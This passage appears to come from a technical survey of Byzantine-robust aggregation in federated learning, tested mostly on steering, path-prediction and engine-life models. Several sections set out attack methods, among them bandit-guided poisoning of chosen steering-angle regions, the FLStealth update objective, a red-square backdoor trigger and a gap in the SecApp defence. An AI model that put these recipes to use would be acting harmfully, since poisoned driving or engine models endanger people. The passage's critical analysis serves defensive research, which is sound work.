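Most of the guarantees so far assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is rarely true of cars. According to *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), honest updates differ mainly because of skewed labels or inputs, very small local datasets, and shifts between settings or users. A fleet of cars training a steering model can have all of these problems. Cars on the plains record few large steering angles, cars in the north photograph snow, and two drivers take the same bend differently. Collecting more frames per car reduces random variation but not these differences.

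Robust rules can fail without any attacker when honest clients differ from one another. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which about half of the clients send +1 and the rest send −1. The mean is close to 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1 or −1, so they ignore almost half of the honest clients.

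### A limit that no rule can beat

Let $f_i$ be the loss of honest client $i$ and $f$ the average over honest clients. The heterogeneity $\zeta^2$ is a limit on how much their gradients differ, for any parameters $w$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla f_i(w) - \nabla f(w)\|^2 \le \zeta^2$$

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if a share $\delta$ of the clients is malicious, then for every training algorithm there are honest losses on which its final parameters $\hat{w}$ satisfy

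$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(\hat{w}) - f^*] \ge \Omega\left(\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(\hat{w})\|^2 \ge \Omega(\delta\zeta^2)$$

Here $f^*$ is the lowest possible loss, $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss function curves, and $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". Longer training does not lower this bound.

The proof compares two scenarios in which the model has a single parameter $w$. A share $\delta$ of the clients, group A, sends updates that fit the loss $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2 - \frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{\delta}}w$, and all the other clients have the loss $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2$.

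1. In one world, everyone is honest. The average loss is $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2 - \zeta\sqrt{\delta}\,w$, which is lowest at $w = \zeta\sqrt{\delta}/\mu$.
2. In the other world, group A is malicious and only pretends to have its loss. The honest loss is $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$.

The server receives the same updates in both worlds, so it ends with the same $w$. In at least one of them, that value is $\zeta\sqrt{\delta}/(2\mu)$ or more from the best one. The squared gradient there is at least $\delta\zeta^2/4$, and the excess loss at least $\delta\zeta^2/(8\mu)$. (The paper prints $4\mu$, which leaves out the factor of one half in the loss.)

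### A car from the mountains

In the earlier example, five lowland cars send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Suppose two cars from a mountain region join them and both send 3.0. If the mountain cars are honest, and send 3.0 because the model steers too little on hairpin bends, the right answer is the mean of all seven, 1.6. If they are malicious, the right answer is the mean of the lowland five, 1.04. Whatever value the server picks, it is off by at least 0.28 in one of the two cases. The median gives 1.1, which is nearly right if the mountain cars are malicious and 0.5 too low if they are honest.

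The same argument gives a worse result within a rare label region, where one malicious car can supply half of the data. Suppose only two cars in a large fleet drive a certain kind of hairpin, and the honest one records 20 degrees while the malicious one records 10. If the honest car had recorded 10 and the malicious one 20, the server would receive the same updates, so the model must be at least 5 degrees off in one of the two cases. The server can identify the honest car only with outside information, such as a root dataset that includes hairpins.

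Karimireddy and colleagues describe one way to avoid the error floor. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, all honest gradients vanish at the optimum, and attackers stand out late in training. Their theorem requires the honest clients' disagreement to stay below a multiple $B$ of the length of the average gradient, with $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ measures the quality of the aggregation rule. Even with $c = 1$ and 10% malicious clients, $B$ must be below 0.41. A steering network would have to reproduce every driver's habits exactly, even when two drivers take the same bend differently. The theorem also covers only the honest clients' average loss, so it guarantees nothing about regions where no honest client drives.

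### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues' repair, bucketing, makes the updates more alike before a robust rule sees them.

1. The server shuffles the clients and divides them into groups of $s$, usually two.
2. It averages the updates in each group.
3. It applies the median, Krum or another robust rule to the group averages.

This grouping resembles the batches that Chen and colleagues used with the geometric median, but the server draws new groups every round, so no honest client is consistently left out. Averaging cuts the variance between honest groups by a factor of $s$. As with those batches, however, one malicious client corrupts its whole group's average, so the share of corrupted groups can be up to $s$ times the share of malicious clients.

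Both effects show up in the seven-car example. The server splits the cars into three pairs and one single car, then takes the median of the four group averages. In six out of seven draws, the two mountain cars land in different groups and the result is between 1.5 and 1.6, which is close to the right answer if they are honest. But if two malicious clients send 100, the same draws corrupt two of the four group averages, which is too many for the median to tolerate, and the result is about 26. Without bucketing, only two of the seven values are corrupted, and the median is 1.1.

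Karimireddy and colleagues tested groups of two on handwritten digits, with each client holding only some of the digits. In one test, no client was malicious, but some digits were much rarer than others. In the other, 5 of 25 clients were malicious and all copied one honest client's updates, which gave that client's data too much weight. No detector can distinguish such a copy from an honest update by its content. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

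| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Copying attack | Copying attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing helped the median and Krum a lot and adds almost no computation, but no robust rule beat the plain mean under the copying attack.

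### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) criticises bucketing because an unlucky shuffle can put malicious updates in too many groups, and it proposes an alternative without randomness.

1. For each of the $n$ updates, the server finds the $n - f$ closest updates, counting the update itself, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients to tolerate.
2. It replaces the update with the average of those $n - f$.
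3. It applies a robust rule to the $n$ mixed updates.

Mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient, the worst-case measure used earlier for Multi-Krum, from $\kappa$ to $\kappa'$, where

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

For the median, the geometric median and Krum, $\kappa$ does not shrink towards zero when fewer clients are malicious. After mixing, it shrinks in proportion to $f/n$, which is within a constant factor of the best any rule can do. That factor is so large, though, that the formula can improve on the original $\kappa$ only if fewer than one client in nine is malicious.

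In the experiments, 4 of the 17 clients were malicious, well above that share, and the digits were spread very unevenly between clients. The table gives each rule's accuracy in per cent under the worst of five attacks. Plain averaging reached 98.0% without an attack.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
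| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

These are the best accuracies reached at any point in training, and a server without test data could not tell when they occurred. Mixing's advantage over bucketing is still large. Mixing compares every pair of updates, so it takes about as much computation as Krum.

Mixing does not help the mountain cars. Each lowland car's five nearest updates are the five lowland ones, so all five become 1.04. The mountain cars' updates become 1.86, and the median of the seven is 1.04. That is the right result if the mountain cars are malicious, but if they are honest, their updates have been wrongly excluded. Bucketing increases the influence of unusual clients while mixing reduces it, and the server cannot determine which is right.

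### Synthetic updates

In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) argue that new rules are unnecessary. Their method, FoundationFL, supplements the clients' updates with artificial ones and still aggregates with the median or trimmed mean.

1. For each parameter, the server notes the largest and smallest values that any client sent. This gives two extreme vectors, $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$.
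2. It scores each client by the distance from its update $g_i$ to the nearer extreme, $s_i = \min(\|g_i - g_{\max}\|, \|g_i - g_{\min}\|)$.
3. It copies the update with the highest score $m$ times, with $m = n/2$ in most of the experiments.
4. It applies the median or trimmed mean to all $n + m$ updates.

The copies make the set more uniform and reduce the share that is malicious. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, adding 50 copies lowers that share from 20% to 13%. The method needs no extra communication. In tests with 20% malicious clients, the trimmed mean's error rate on handwritten digits ranged from 6% to 27% under seven attacks, and FoundationFL kept it at 5% under all of them. On phone-sensor data from 30 people, whose data naturally differ, FoundationFL cut the worst error rate from 26% to 9%. All the tasks were classification.

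The theory behind these results is weaker. The proofs assume that the server makes its artificial updates from a clean dataset, but the algorithm instead copies an update from a client that might be malicious. In the seven-client example, suppose one malicious client sends 100 and the other sends 50. The extremes are 100 and 0.9, so the update of 50 has by far the highest score. Adding three copies of it raises the median to 25.6, compared with 1.1 without the method. Fang and colleagues also describe a high score as a sign that an update is malicious, which contradicts choosing the update with the highest score, so their code may differ from the printed formula.

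Honest clients in the minority also lose influence. When the mountain cars send 3.0, the server copies the update of 1.2 three times, and the median is 1.2.

### Bending updates towards a trusted direction

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* takes a middle course between keeping an unusual update and discarding it. The server computes a reference update $r$ on a root dataset, as in FLTrust, and replaces each client's update $g$ with

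$$v = (1 - \lambda)\frac{\|r\|}{\|g\|}\,g + \lambda\,r, \qquad \lambda = c\,\big(1 - \cos(g, r)\big)$$

where $c$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $r = (1, 0)$, $c = 0.5$, and a mountain car sends (−0.6, 0.8). FLTrust would give this update a weight of zero. Here $\lambda = 0.8$ and the update becomes (0.68, 0.16), which keeps a fifth of what was unusual about it. A malicious car that sent the same update would keep a fifth as well.

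The convergence theorem covers neural networks and any share of malicious clients, but it assumes that honest updates agree with the reference on average. Its conditions on $c$ also depend on the number of malicious clients and the direction of their updates, neither of which is available to the server.

### When poisoned data is as harmful as poisoned updates

An operator might hope to avoid the worst of this by securing the training software, so that an attacker can corrupt only data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, show that this may not help. They study personalised federated learning, in which each client $n$ has its own model $\theta_n$ and the server keeps a shared model $\rho$. Training minimises

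$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \sum_n \lambda\|\rho - \theta_n\|^2$$

where $L_n$ is the client's loss on its data $D_n$, and the second sum keeps the models close together. They prove that if an attacker can steer $\rho$ to some target by sending arbitrary gradients that settle down over time, then a poisoned dataset exists that brings $\rho$ as close to that target as the attacker likes. The proof turns one attack into the other.

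1. Suppose the malicious gradient settles at $g$ and the shared model at the target $\theta^\dagger$. A client whose own model is fixed at $\theta^\dagger - g/(2\lambda)$ pulls on $\rho$ in exactly the same way.
2. The attacker uses that fixed model to label a large number of examples. Normal training on them recovers the model, and the software does the rest.

The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate, and a guarantee that a client with enough data recovers the model that produced its labels. Linear regression with squared error meets the last condition if the inputs are bounded and varied enough. An attacker then needs only one poisoned example, but its label has to grow with the square of the number of clients. Steering angles have a limited range, so the attacker would need many ordinary-looking examples instead. The theorem covers deep networks only when the clients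 retrain just the last layer.

In an experiment with a simple digit classifier, ten honest clients held 6,000 images each. One attacker with 2,000 poisoned images made the shared model classify each digit as the next one up. Replacing the squared distance in the formula with the plain distance, which limits any one client's influence, stopped the gradient version of the attack.

A later paper, *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024), shows without assuming convexity that clients who train honestly on corrupted data can force an error proportional to $\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$, the same lower bound as for arbitrary updates. This holds for smooth losses whose gradient is large wherever the loss is far from its minimum. The trimmed mean with momentum matches that bound against both kinds of attacker,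 so a defence designed only for corrupted data could not do better in the worst case.

### When the plain mean does better

Those results put no limit on how far poisoned data can push a gradient. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, add one. Their malicious clients falsify labels but leave the inputs and the training software alone. The key assumption is that at every parameter value, a poisoned client's gradient is within a distance $A$ of the average honest gradient. Let $\xi$ be the largest such distance for an honest client. As training continues, the squared gradient of the honest loss falls to a level of order

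$$\delta^2 A^2 \ \text{ for the mean}, \qquad \rho^2 \xi^2 \ \text{ for a robust rule}$$

with the same hidden constants. Here $\rho$ is the rule's own error coefficient (not the shared model above), and for any rule it is at least $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ until that reaches 1.

If honest clients differ so much that $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, the mean has the better bound, because discarding an honest client then does as much harm as admitting a poisoned one. With $A = \xi$ and 10% malicious clients, the bound is $0.010\,\xi^2$ for the mean and at best $0.016\,\xi^2$ for a robust rule. With 30% malicious clients, the corresponding values are $0.09\,\xi^2$ and $0.56\,\xi^2$. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the mean does better in any particular case.

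In the experiments, one of ten clients flipped its labels. When each client held a single class, the mean was the most accurate rule on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, although no rule matched the accuracy of training without an attack. The trimmed mean failed on CIFAR-10. When all clients had similar data, the mean was clearly the worst rule for a simple digit classifier. A fleet of cars falls between these two cases, since most cars drive on straight roads but few drive on hairpins.

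### Does the assumption hold for steering angles?

Peng and colleagues prove their assumption only for softmax regression, a linear classifier whose gradients are bounded because its outputs are probabilities. Squared error is different. For a linear model with inputs $x$ and labels $y$, let $M_k$ be client $k$'s average of $xx^\top$ and $c_k$ its average of $yx$, with $M$ and $c$ the averages over honest clients. The distance that $A$ must bound is the length of

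$$\nabla f_k(w) - \nabla f(w) = 2(M_k - M)\,w - 2(c_k - c)$$

If labels are unbounded, an attacker can make $c_k$ arbitrarily large, so no finite $A$ exists and the result does not apply. This would be the case if an attacker could report any house price or remaining engine life.

Steering angles are bounded, so if no angle exceeds $S$ and no input is longer than $R$, the label term is at most $4SR$. The other term still grows with $w$ whenever cars see different roads, so the assumption fails at very large parameter values even when the labels are honest. It holds for a linear model, or a neural network with smooth activations, if training keeps the parameters within a fixed range. Huber loss would be safer for a linear model because it limits each example's gradient whatever the label or the parameters.

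A finite $A$ can still be much larger than $\xi$. For the network's output bias alone, the gradient is twice the mean prediction error, so if honest cars' mean errors are within 2 degrees of the fleet average, $\xi$ is 4. If the steering wheel turns 450 degrees each way, a car that labels every frame 450 degrees makes $A$ about 900. The mean's bound is then about 50,000 times what it would be at $A = \xi$, and a robust rule is far better.

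In the earlier ten-car example of a small regional attack, 180 of the malicious car's 1,000 frames showed sharp bends. Shifting their labels by 5 degrees changes the car's bias gradient by 1.8. This is well within the honest range of 4, so the theory gives no reason to prefer a robust rule to the mean. But the mean does not protect the region either. The attack changes the average gradient by only 0.18, about as much as the random variation in one honest car's update, yet this is enough to cause the 2.5-degree error on sharp left-hand bends calculated earlier. The limit $A$ does not apply to an attacker who can also alter updates.

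## Experiments on driving: steering angles and planned paths

In 2023, Wang and colleagues described an attack on federated steering models similar to the small regional attack in these calculations. It poisons one range of steering angles per round, using the results of earlier rounds to choose the range. Few other experiments poison a federated driving model that outputs a number. The most detailed of them, by Garg and colleagues, tests eight defences on path prediction.

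### Choosing which steering angles to poison

An attacker who can corrupt only a few frames has to choose which ones. Some label regions may be easier to corrupt, and the server's defence may block some changes better than others, but the attacker doesn't know which in advance. Wang and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to try other machines in case one pays better than the best so far, without wasting too much money on bad ones.

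A common solution is the upper confidence bound, which gives each option $k$ the score

$$\bar{r}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_k}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_k$ is the average reward from option $k$ so far, $n_k$ is the number of times the gambler has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of tries. The second term is a bonus for options with few tries. The gambler always picks the option with the highest score.

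In a steering attack, each option is a label region. The reward for choosing a region could be how far the global model's predictions there moved towards the false labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds, an attacker's records might look like this (the rewards are invented).

| Label region | Times poisoned | Average reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp left | 8 | 0.6 | 1.47 |
| Gentle left | 3 | 0.3 | 1.71 |
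| Straight | 4 | 0.1 | 1.32 |
| Gentle right | 3 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Sharp right | 2 | 0.5 | 2.23 |

The attacker poisons sharp right-hand bends next. Sharp left-hand bends have a higher average, but two tries are too few to rule out that right-hand bends are better.

The attack is black-box, meaning it does not rely on the model's internal workings. It should also adapt to a defence the attacker knows nothing about, because if the server filters out the poison in one region, the reward there falls and the attacker moves to another.

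With these rewards, the attacker would probably target rare regions, because poisoning lasts longer there. In the earlier model of how honest clients correct an offset, with 90 honest clients out of 100, an error in a region with 2% of the frames takes about 38 rounds to halve after the attacker stops, compared with little more than one round for a region with half of the frames.

An attacker can learn from past rounds only if it has taken part in enough of them. If four of 40 clients collude and the server draws ten clients per round, about 21 of 30 rounds include at least one colluder. With ten label regions, that allows only about two tries per region. A lone attacker in a large fleet, where the server might select each car once in a thousand rounds, would have almost nothing to learn from.

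Wang and colleagues report that their attack outperformed baseline poisoning attacks and that they also considered defences. Their abstract is evidence that choosing regions helps an attacker, but it gives no error figures and names no defences, so it is not evidence for or against any particular defence.

### Predicting a path from one image

The model in Garg and colleagues' study takes one camera image and predicts 17 points along the path the car will follow. The images come from the Zenseact Open Dataset, which Zenseact collected over two years in 14 European countries. About 80,000 of its 100,000 traffic scenes were usable. The labels come from the recording car's satellite positioning and motion sensors.

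The points are 5 metres apart up to 40 metres, then 10 metres apart up to 80, then 15 metres apart up to 155. This is the likely meaning, as the paper does not state the unit and its printed formula for the last five points has an extra factor. Each point has three coordinates, so the network has 51 outputs. The network combines MobileNet-V3, an image network designed for phones, with three new layers. Training minimises the absolute error with the Adam optimiser.

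The researchers randomly split 72,000 training images across 30 rounds and 40 clients, giving each client 60 new images per round. The clients discard their old images because a real car may not have room to store them. Each client selected for a round makes three passes over its 60 images.

The main measure is the global model's test error, averaged over the last ten rounds and over ten runs. The error at each point is the sum of the absolute errors in its three coordinates, probably in metres. Plain averaging without an attack had an error of 3.11.

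### FLStealth and three simpler attacks

In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients multiply every true path by −100. In the gradient-ascent attack, they train the model to increase its error. In the shuffling attack, they shuffle 100 random rows in the weight matrix of each linear layer.

The study introduces a fourth attack, FLStealth, designed to do as much damage as possible while keeping the malicious model close to an honest one.

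1. The malicious client trains an honest model $\theta_H$ on its data, as any other client would.
2. It starts a second model $\theta_B$ from the same global model and trains it to minimise

$$-\kappa\,\ell(\theta_B) + \text{MSE}(\theta_H, \theta_B)$$

3. It sends $\theta_B$ to the server.

The first term rewards a high prediction error $\ell$. The second is the mean squared difference between the two models' parameters, which is usually far smaller than the prediction error, so Garg and colleagues set $\kappa$ to $10^{-9}$. The table shows the test error for each combination of attack and defence.

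| Defence | No attack | Label flipping | Gradient ascent | Shuffling | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (averaging) | 3.11 | 7.92 | 250 | 4.40 | 342 billion |
| Krum | 3.56 | 3.38 | 3.52 | 3.46 | 5.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 4.69 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 4.02 | 7.55 | 3.18 | 3.26 million |
| PCA defence | 3.26 | 3.40 | 4.74 | 3.19 | 2.19 billion |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.77 | 3.13 | 484 |
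| LFR | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.99 | 3.07 | 42.5 |
| Loss Defence | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.10 | 4.44 | 3.03 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

FLStealth did more damage than the other attacks under every defence except Loss Defence, where it had no effect. LossFusion was the only defence that kept the error close to 3 under all four attacks.

Errors this large are possible because regression error has no upper limit, whereas a classifier's accuracy cannot fall below zero. They also make the averages hard to interpret. If the trimmed mean had an error of 33 million in one run and 3 in the other nine, its average would be 3.3 million. A median over the runs, or a count of failed runs, would have been more informative.

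Some of the trimmed mean's failures may be due to chance. The server dropped the two highest and two lowest values, and by the earlier calculation about 72% of runs include at least one round with more than two malicious clients.

FLStealth's small steps help explain why comparing updates did not stop it. With 60 images in batches of 32, a client takes two steps per pass. An honest client makes three passes, or six steps, at a learning rate of 0.001, and the attacker makes 15 passes, or 30 steps, at 0.0001. Adam rarely moves a parameter by much more than the learning rate in one step, so an honest client can change a parameter by about 0.006 per round and the attacker, if it also uses Adam, by about 0.003. The damage would then come from many small changes that all increase the error. Norm clipping, which limits the size of an update, would probably not have caught these changes, but it was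 not among the eight defences tested.

Loss Defence stopped FLStealth because it measures the error of each client's own model, which the attack increases. Garg and colleagues note that a lower $\kappa$ would make the attack harder for Loss Defence to detect but also less harmful. They did not tune the attack to evade Loss Defence, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an adaptive attacker.

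Krum and Multi-Krum limited the error under FLStealth to 5.42 and 4.69, respectively, even though Krum's guarantee did not apply. The guarantee covers at most three malicious clients out of ten, but the experiment used $f = 4$, for which the formula in Krum's noise condition divides by zero. Without an attack, the two rules had errors 14% and 11% higher than plain averaging.

Differences of less than about 0.2 in the table mean little. Krum's error was 0.18 lower under label flipping than without an attack, though the attack is very unlikely to have improved the model.

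The label-flipping result also depends on the loss function. Absolute error limits the influence of such extreme labels, which helps explain why the error without a defence rose only to 7.92. The test is therefore weak evidence about steering models trained on squared error, where the same labels would do more harm but be much easier to detect.

### The Off-Track Attack

The study's backdoor, the Off-Track Attack, uses the red square described earlier. Garg and colleagues chose it after trying several designs. The colour and number of squares made no difference, but the attack weakened when the square's height was around 5% of the image's, and they settled on 10%. A square in the centre worked best, but they considered this position unrealistic and placed the square at random.

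The experiments also included three false paths: a turn at the end, a straight line and a zigzag. Only the turn worked, so an attacker can't necessarily teach a regression model any output they like.

The backdoor needed little data. On average, each round included one malicious client, which put the square on 18 of its 60 images. Over the whole run, that made about 540 triggered images, or 3% of the 18,000 images that the selected clients used.

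To measure the backdoor, the researchers added the square to the test images, left the true paths unchanged and compared the error with the error on the original images. The figures are averages over five runs. The last column is calculated from the others on the assumption that the whole increase in error falls on the last five points, the ones the attacker changed.

| Defence | Error on clean images | Error with the square | Increase | Increase at the last five points |
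|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (averaging) | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 | 1.33 |
| Loss Defence | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| PCA defence | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 | 1.33 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The paper reports an increase of 0.33 for LFR, but the scores it gives, 3.31 and 2.92, differ by 0.39. The row above also lists 0.33, so the figure may be a copying error. If the scores are right, LFR and FLTrust both did slightly worse than no defence.

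When Garg and colleagues examined the model's predictions under Multi-Krum, they found that it still predicted the attacker's path when the square was present, although the defence had at first appeared to almost remove the backdoor.

Averaging over 17 points explains part of this mismatch, and using absolute error may explain more. A shift to the right increases the error of paths that were already too far right but reduces the error of those too far left. If the sideways error at the far points were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 metres, a shift of 1.6 metres would raise the mean absolute error by only 0.20 metres, the increase measured with Multi-Krum. The increase of 1.12 metres without a defence would correspond to a shift of 3.8 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. The average signed error would have shown such a shift directly.

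The study also does not report the error of an unpoisoned model on images with the square, which makes the increases harder to interpret. The square covers part of the road or its surroundings, and this could raise the error a little even without a backdoor.

One test used a more realistic trigger, with a person showing the square on a computer screen. The researchers took a photograph of this scene on a road in Singapore and made a second version without the person. The model trained with LossFusion predicted a reasonable path for the version without the person, but for the original it predicted a path to the right when the correct path was to the left. This is only one scene, but it shows that the backdoor can survive the defence that did best against the untargeted attacks.

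The backdoor's effect on a moving car is less clear. The last five points are 95 to 155 metres ahead, and a car at 90 km/h takes 3.8 seconds to reach the first of them. A car that predicts a new path for every image would mostly follow the nearer points, so a false turn that always starts 95 metres ahead might have little effect on its steering. The study did not simulate a car following the predicted paths.

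### What the random split leaves out

Garg and colleagues divided the images among the clients at random, so each client had a similar mix of roads and weather. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since successive frames from one car share the same surroundings.

Splitting the data randomly among clients favours defences that discard clients. LFR and Loss Defence removed four of the ten clients in every round, but without an attack they did slightly better than plain averaging. When all clients have similar data, any six of them can represent all ten. That would not be true if only one car in a round had driven on hairpin bends.

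The researchers also configured most of the defences for four malicious clients, the true number in the whole federation, which an operator would not know.

The set-up would need changes to test regional poisoning, because a client with 60 images has about one frame per round to falsify in a region with 2% of the frames. The study also reports only average errors, which don't show whether any defence protected predictions on sharp bends.

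### A defence for steering with a 2% attack success rate

In *SecFedDrive* (2024), Kumar, Ebbrecht and colleagues reported much better results against a backdoor in steering models. They used 39,087 images from the Udacity driving dataset, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and 73,235 from the Carla simulator. Up to five of the ten clients were malicious and added a small patch of altered pixels to their images.

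Their defence has two layers. The first, the residual check, compares each image with the previous one before training and removes it if the difference is unusually large. The second is based on Neural Cleanse, the class-by-class search for triggers described earlier. The defence then removes neurons that react strongly to the trigger it finds and retrains the model.

| Malicious clients out of 10 | No defence | Residual check only | Neural Cleanse only | Both |
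|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6% | 32.4% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 33.8% | 5.4% | 2.1% |

These are the backdoor's success rates, but the paper does not say how many degrees of steering error count as a success. It describes the attack as making the model choose a target class, and its trigger search uses cross-entropy, a classification loss. The 2% figure therefore cannot be converted into a steering error.

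The defence also relies on clients' cooperation, because the residual check runs before training and a malicious client could skip it. The check might protect an honest client whose camera images an outsider has altered, but a trigger that stays in view for several frames might not cause a large difference between frames. Kumar and colleagues also mention false alarms, since a squirrel that suddenly runs onto the road could look like an attack.

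In the second layer, each client reports to the server the smallest change that triggers the target output, and a malicious client could falsify this report. According to the paper, this change should be unusually small for a backdoored client, but the printed rule mistakenly flags clients with an unusually large one.

Neither defence layer addresses falsified steering angles. A regional attack does not alter the images, so there is nothing for the residual check to detect and no trigger for Neural Cleanse to reconstruct. Error on clean data would not reveal even the backdoor, since the undefended model's loss on Udacity was 0.107 without attackers and 0.106 with five.

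### Braking and accelerating on a simulated highway

In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) test how a poisoned model drives. They train a network that sets a car's acceleration anywhere between −12 and 3 m/s². The output is continuous, as in regression, but the network learns from rewards and penalties (reinforcement learning) instead of labelled examples. Its inputs are the distances to the vehicles in front and behind, and the speeds and accelerations of all three vehicles. It receives a large penalty for a collision.

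The simulator recreates a highway in Baltimore from drone recordings. Ten clients train in different scenarios, and two of them are malicious. The table shows what percentage of more than 50,000 test scenarios ended without a collision under six established rules and the paper's own defence, SecApp.

| Rule | Fang et al.'s attack on the trimmed mean | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
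| Averaging | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 10.3 |
| Median | 7.1 | 10.2 | 100 | 13.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 7.1 | 23.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Krum | 100 | 27.3 | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| FLTrust | 100 | 100 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| FLAME | 100 | 29.2 | 12.0 | 100 |
| SecApp | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every rule scored 100% without an attack, but each of the six established rules failed against at least one of these four attacks. Testing Krum against only the first attack would have made it look perfectly safe.

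All the rates are either 100% or below 30%. The test can therefore show that a model has become useless, but it is little help in detecting smaller errors, such as braking slightly late at one range of distances. A rate printed as 100.0% could include up to 25 collisions in 50,000 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues give 99.95%, the lowest rate that rounds to 100.0%, as the minimum for deployment.

SecApp works in three steps.

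1. The server finds the gradients that lie within a set distance of more than half of the others, and picks the one closest to their mean as the centre.
2. It measures the distance $D$ between this centre and the previous round's aggregate.
3. It averages all gradients that lie within $\lambda D$ of the previous aggregate.

The collision-free rate depends heavily on $\lambda$. Under the Min-Sum attack, it was 100% with $\lambda = 10$ but 15% with $\lambda = 1$ and 23% with $\lambda = 100$. An operator would have to find a good value without knowing which attack to expect.

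Even $\lambda = 10$ leaves an attacker a lot of room. The last step considers all gradients, including those that failed the first step. Suppose eight honest clients all move by $D$ from the previous aggregate, and two malicious ones move by $10D$ in the opposite direction. The average is then

$$\frac{8D - 2 \times 10D}{10} = -1.2\,D$$

so the model moves the wrong way. SecApp also scored 100% under an attack whose designer had full knowledge of the system, but that attack may not have used this gap.

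### The missing experiment

Other recent work on poisoning in federated driving deals with classification. *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (Mia and Amini, 2025) compared 14 aggregation rules on traffic-light recognition, with 5 of 20 clients malicious. Plain averaging lost less than two percentage points of accuracy under six of the seven attacks. The seventh, which combined a backdoor with enlarged updates, reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 51.3%. The task was too easy for the other six attacks to reveal much difference between averaging and the better defences. Because the model predicts labels, the experiment also cannot show how far an attack would shift a steering angle.

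*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies the safety messages that cars send one another, which contain continuous values such as position and speed. The attacker alters these values in benign messages but leaves the labels correct, so the model learns to accept similar false messages. The model's output is again a class, benign or malicious. The defence relabels suspicious messages labelled benign as malicious, but a steering angle has no such alternative label.

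No steering or path-prediction study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a federated defence against small label shifts in a chosen region. Wang and colleagues targeted regions of the steering range in 2023, but nobody seems to have repeated their attack against the newer defences. The missing experiment would divide the training data by car or by road, shift the labels in one region by a few degrees, and measure the error in that region under each defence.

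## Experiments on engine wear, network traffic and other regression tasks

Engineers train models to predict an aircraft engine's remaining life from its sensors. The most dangerous error is to predict a long life for a worn engine, so the label region that matters most is the last few dozen flights before a failure. Federated learning appeals to airlines because they treat sensor data as a trade secret. A federation of airlines may have only a handful of members. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks on such a federation.

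### Hiding an engine failure

The data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of jet engines that run until they fail. Each of four clients has data from 50 engines. At two clients, only the high-pressure compressor wears out, while at the other two the fan can wear out as well. The model takes 17 sensor readings over 30 cycles and predicts the remaining life in cycles, capped at 125. It also outputs an alarm that should sound when 30 cycles or fewer remain. Training minimises the Huber loss on the remaining life plus half the classification loss on the alarm. All four clients take part in each of the 50 rounds.

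The backdoor works as follows.

1. The attacker picks 30% of its sensor windows at random.
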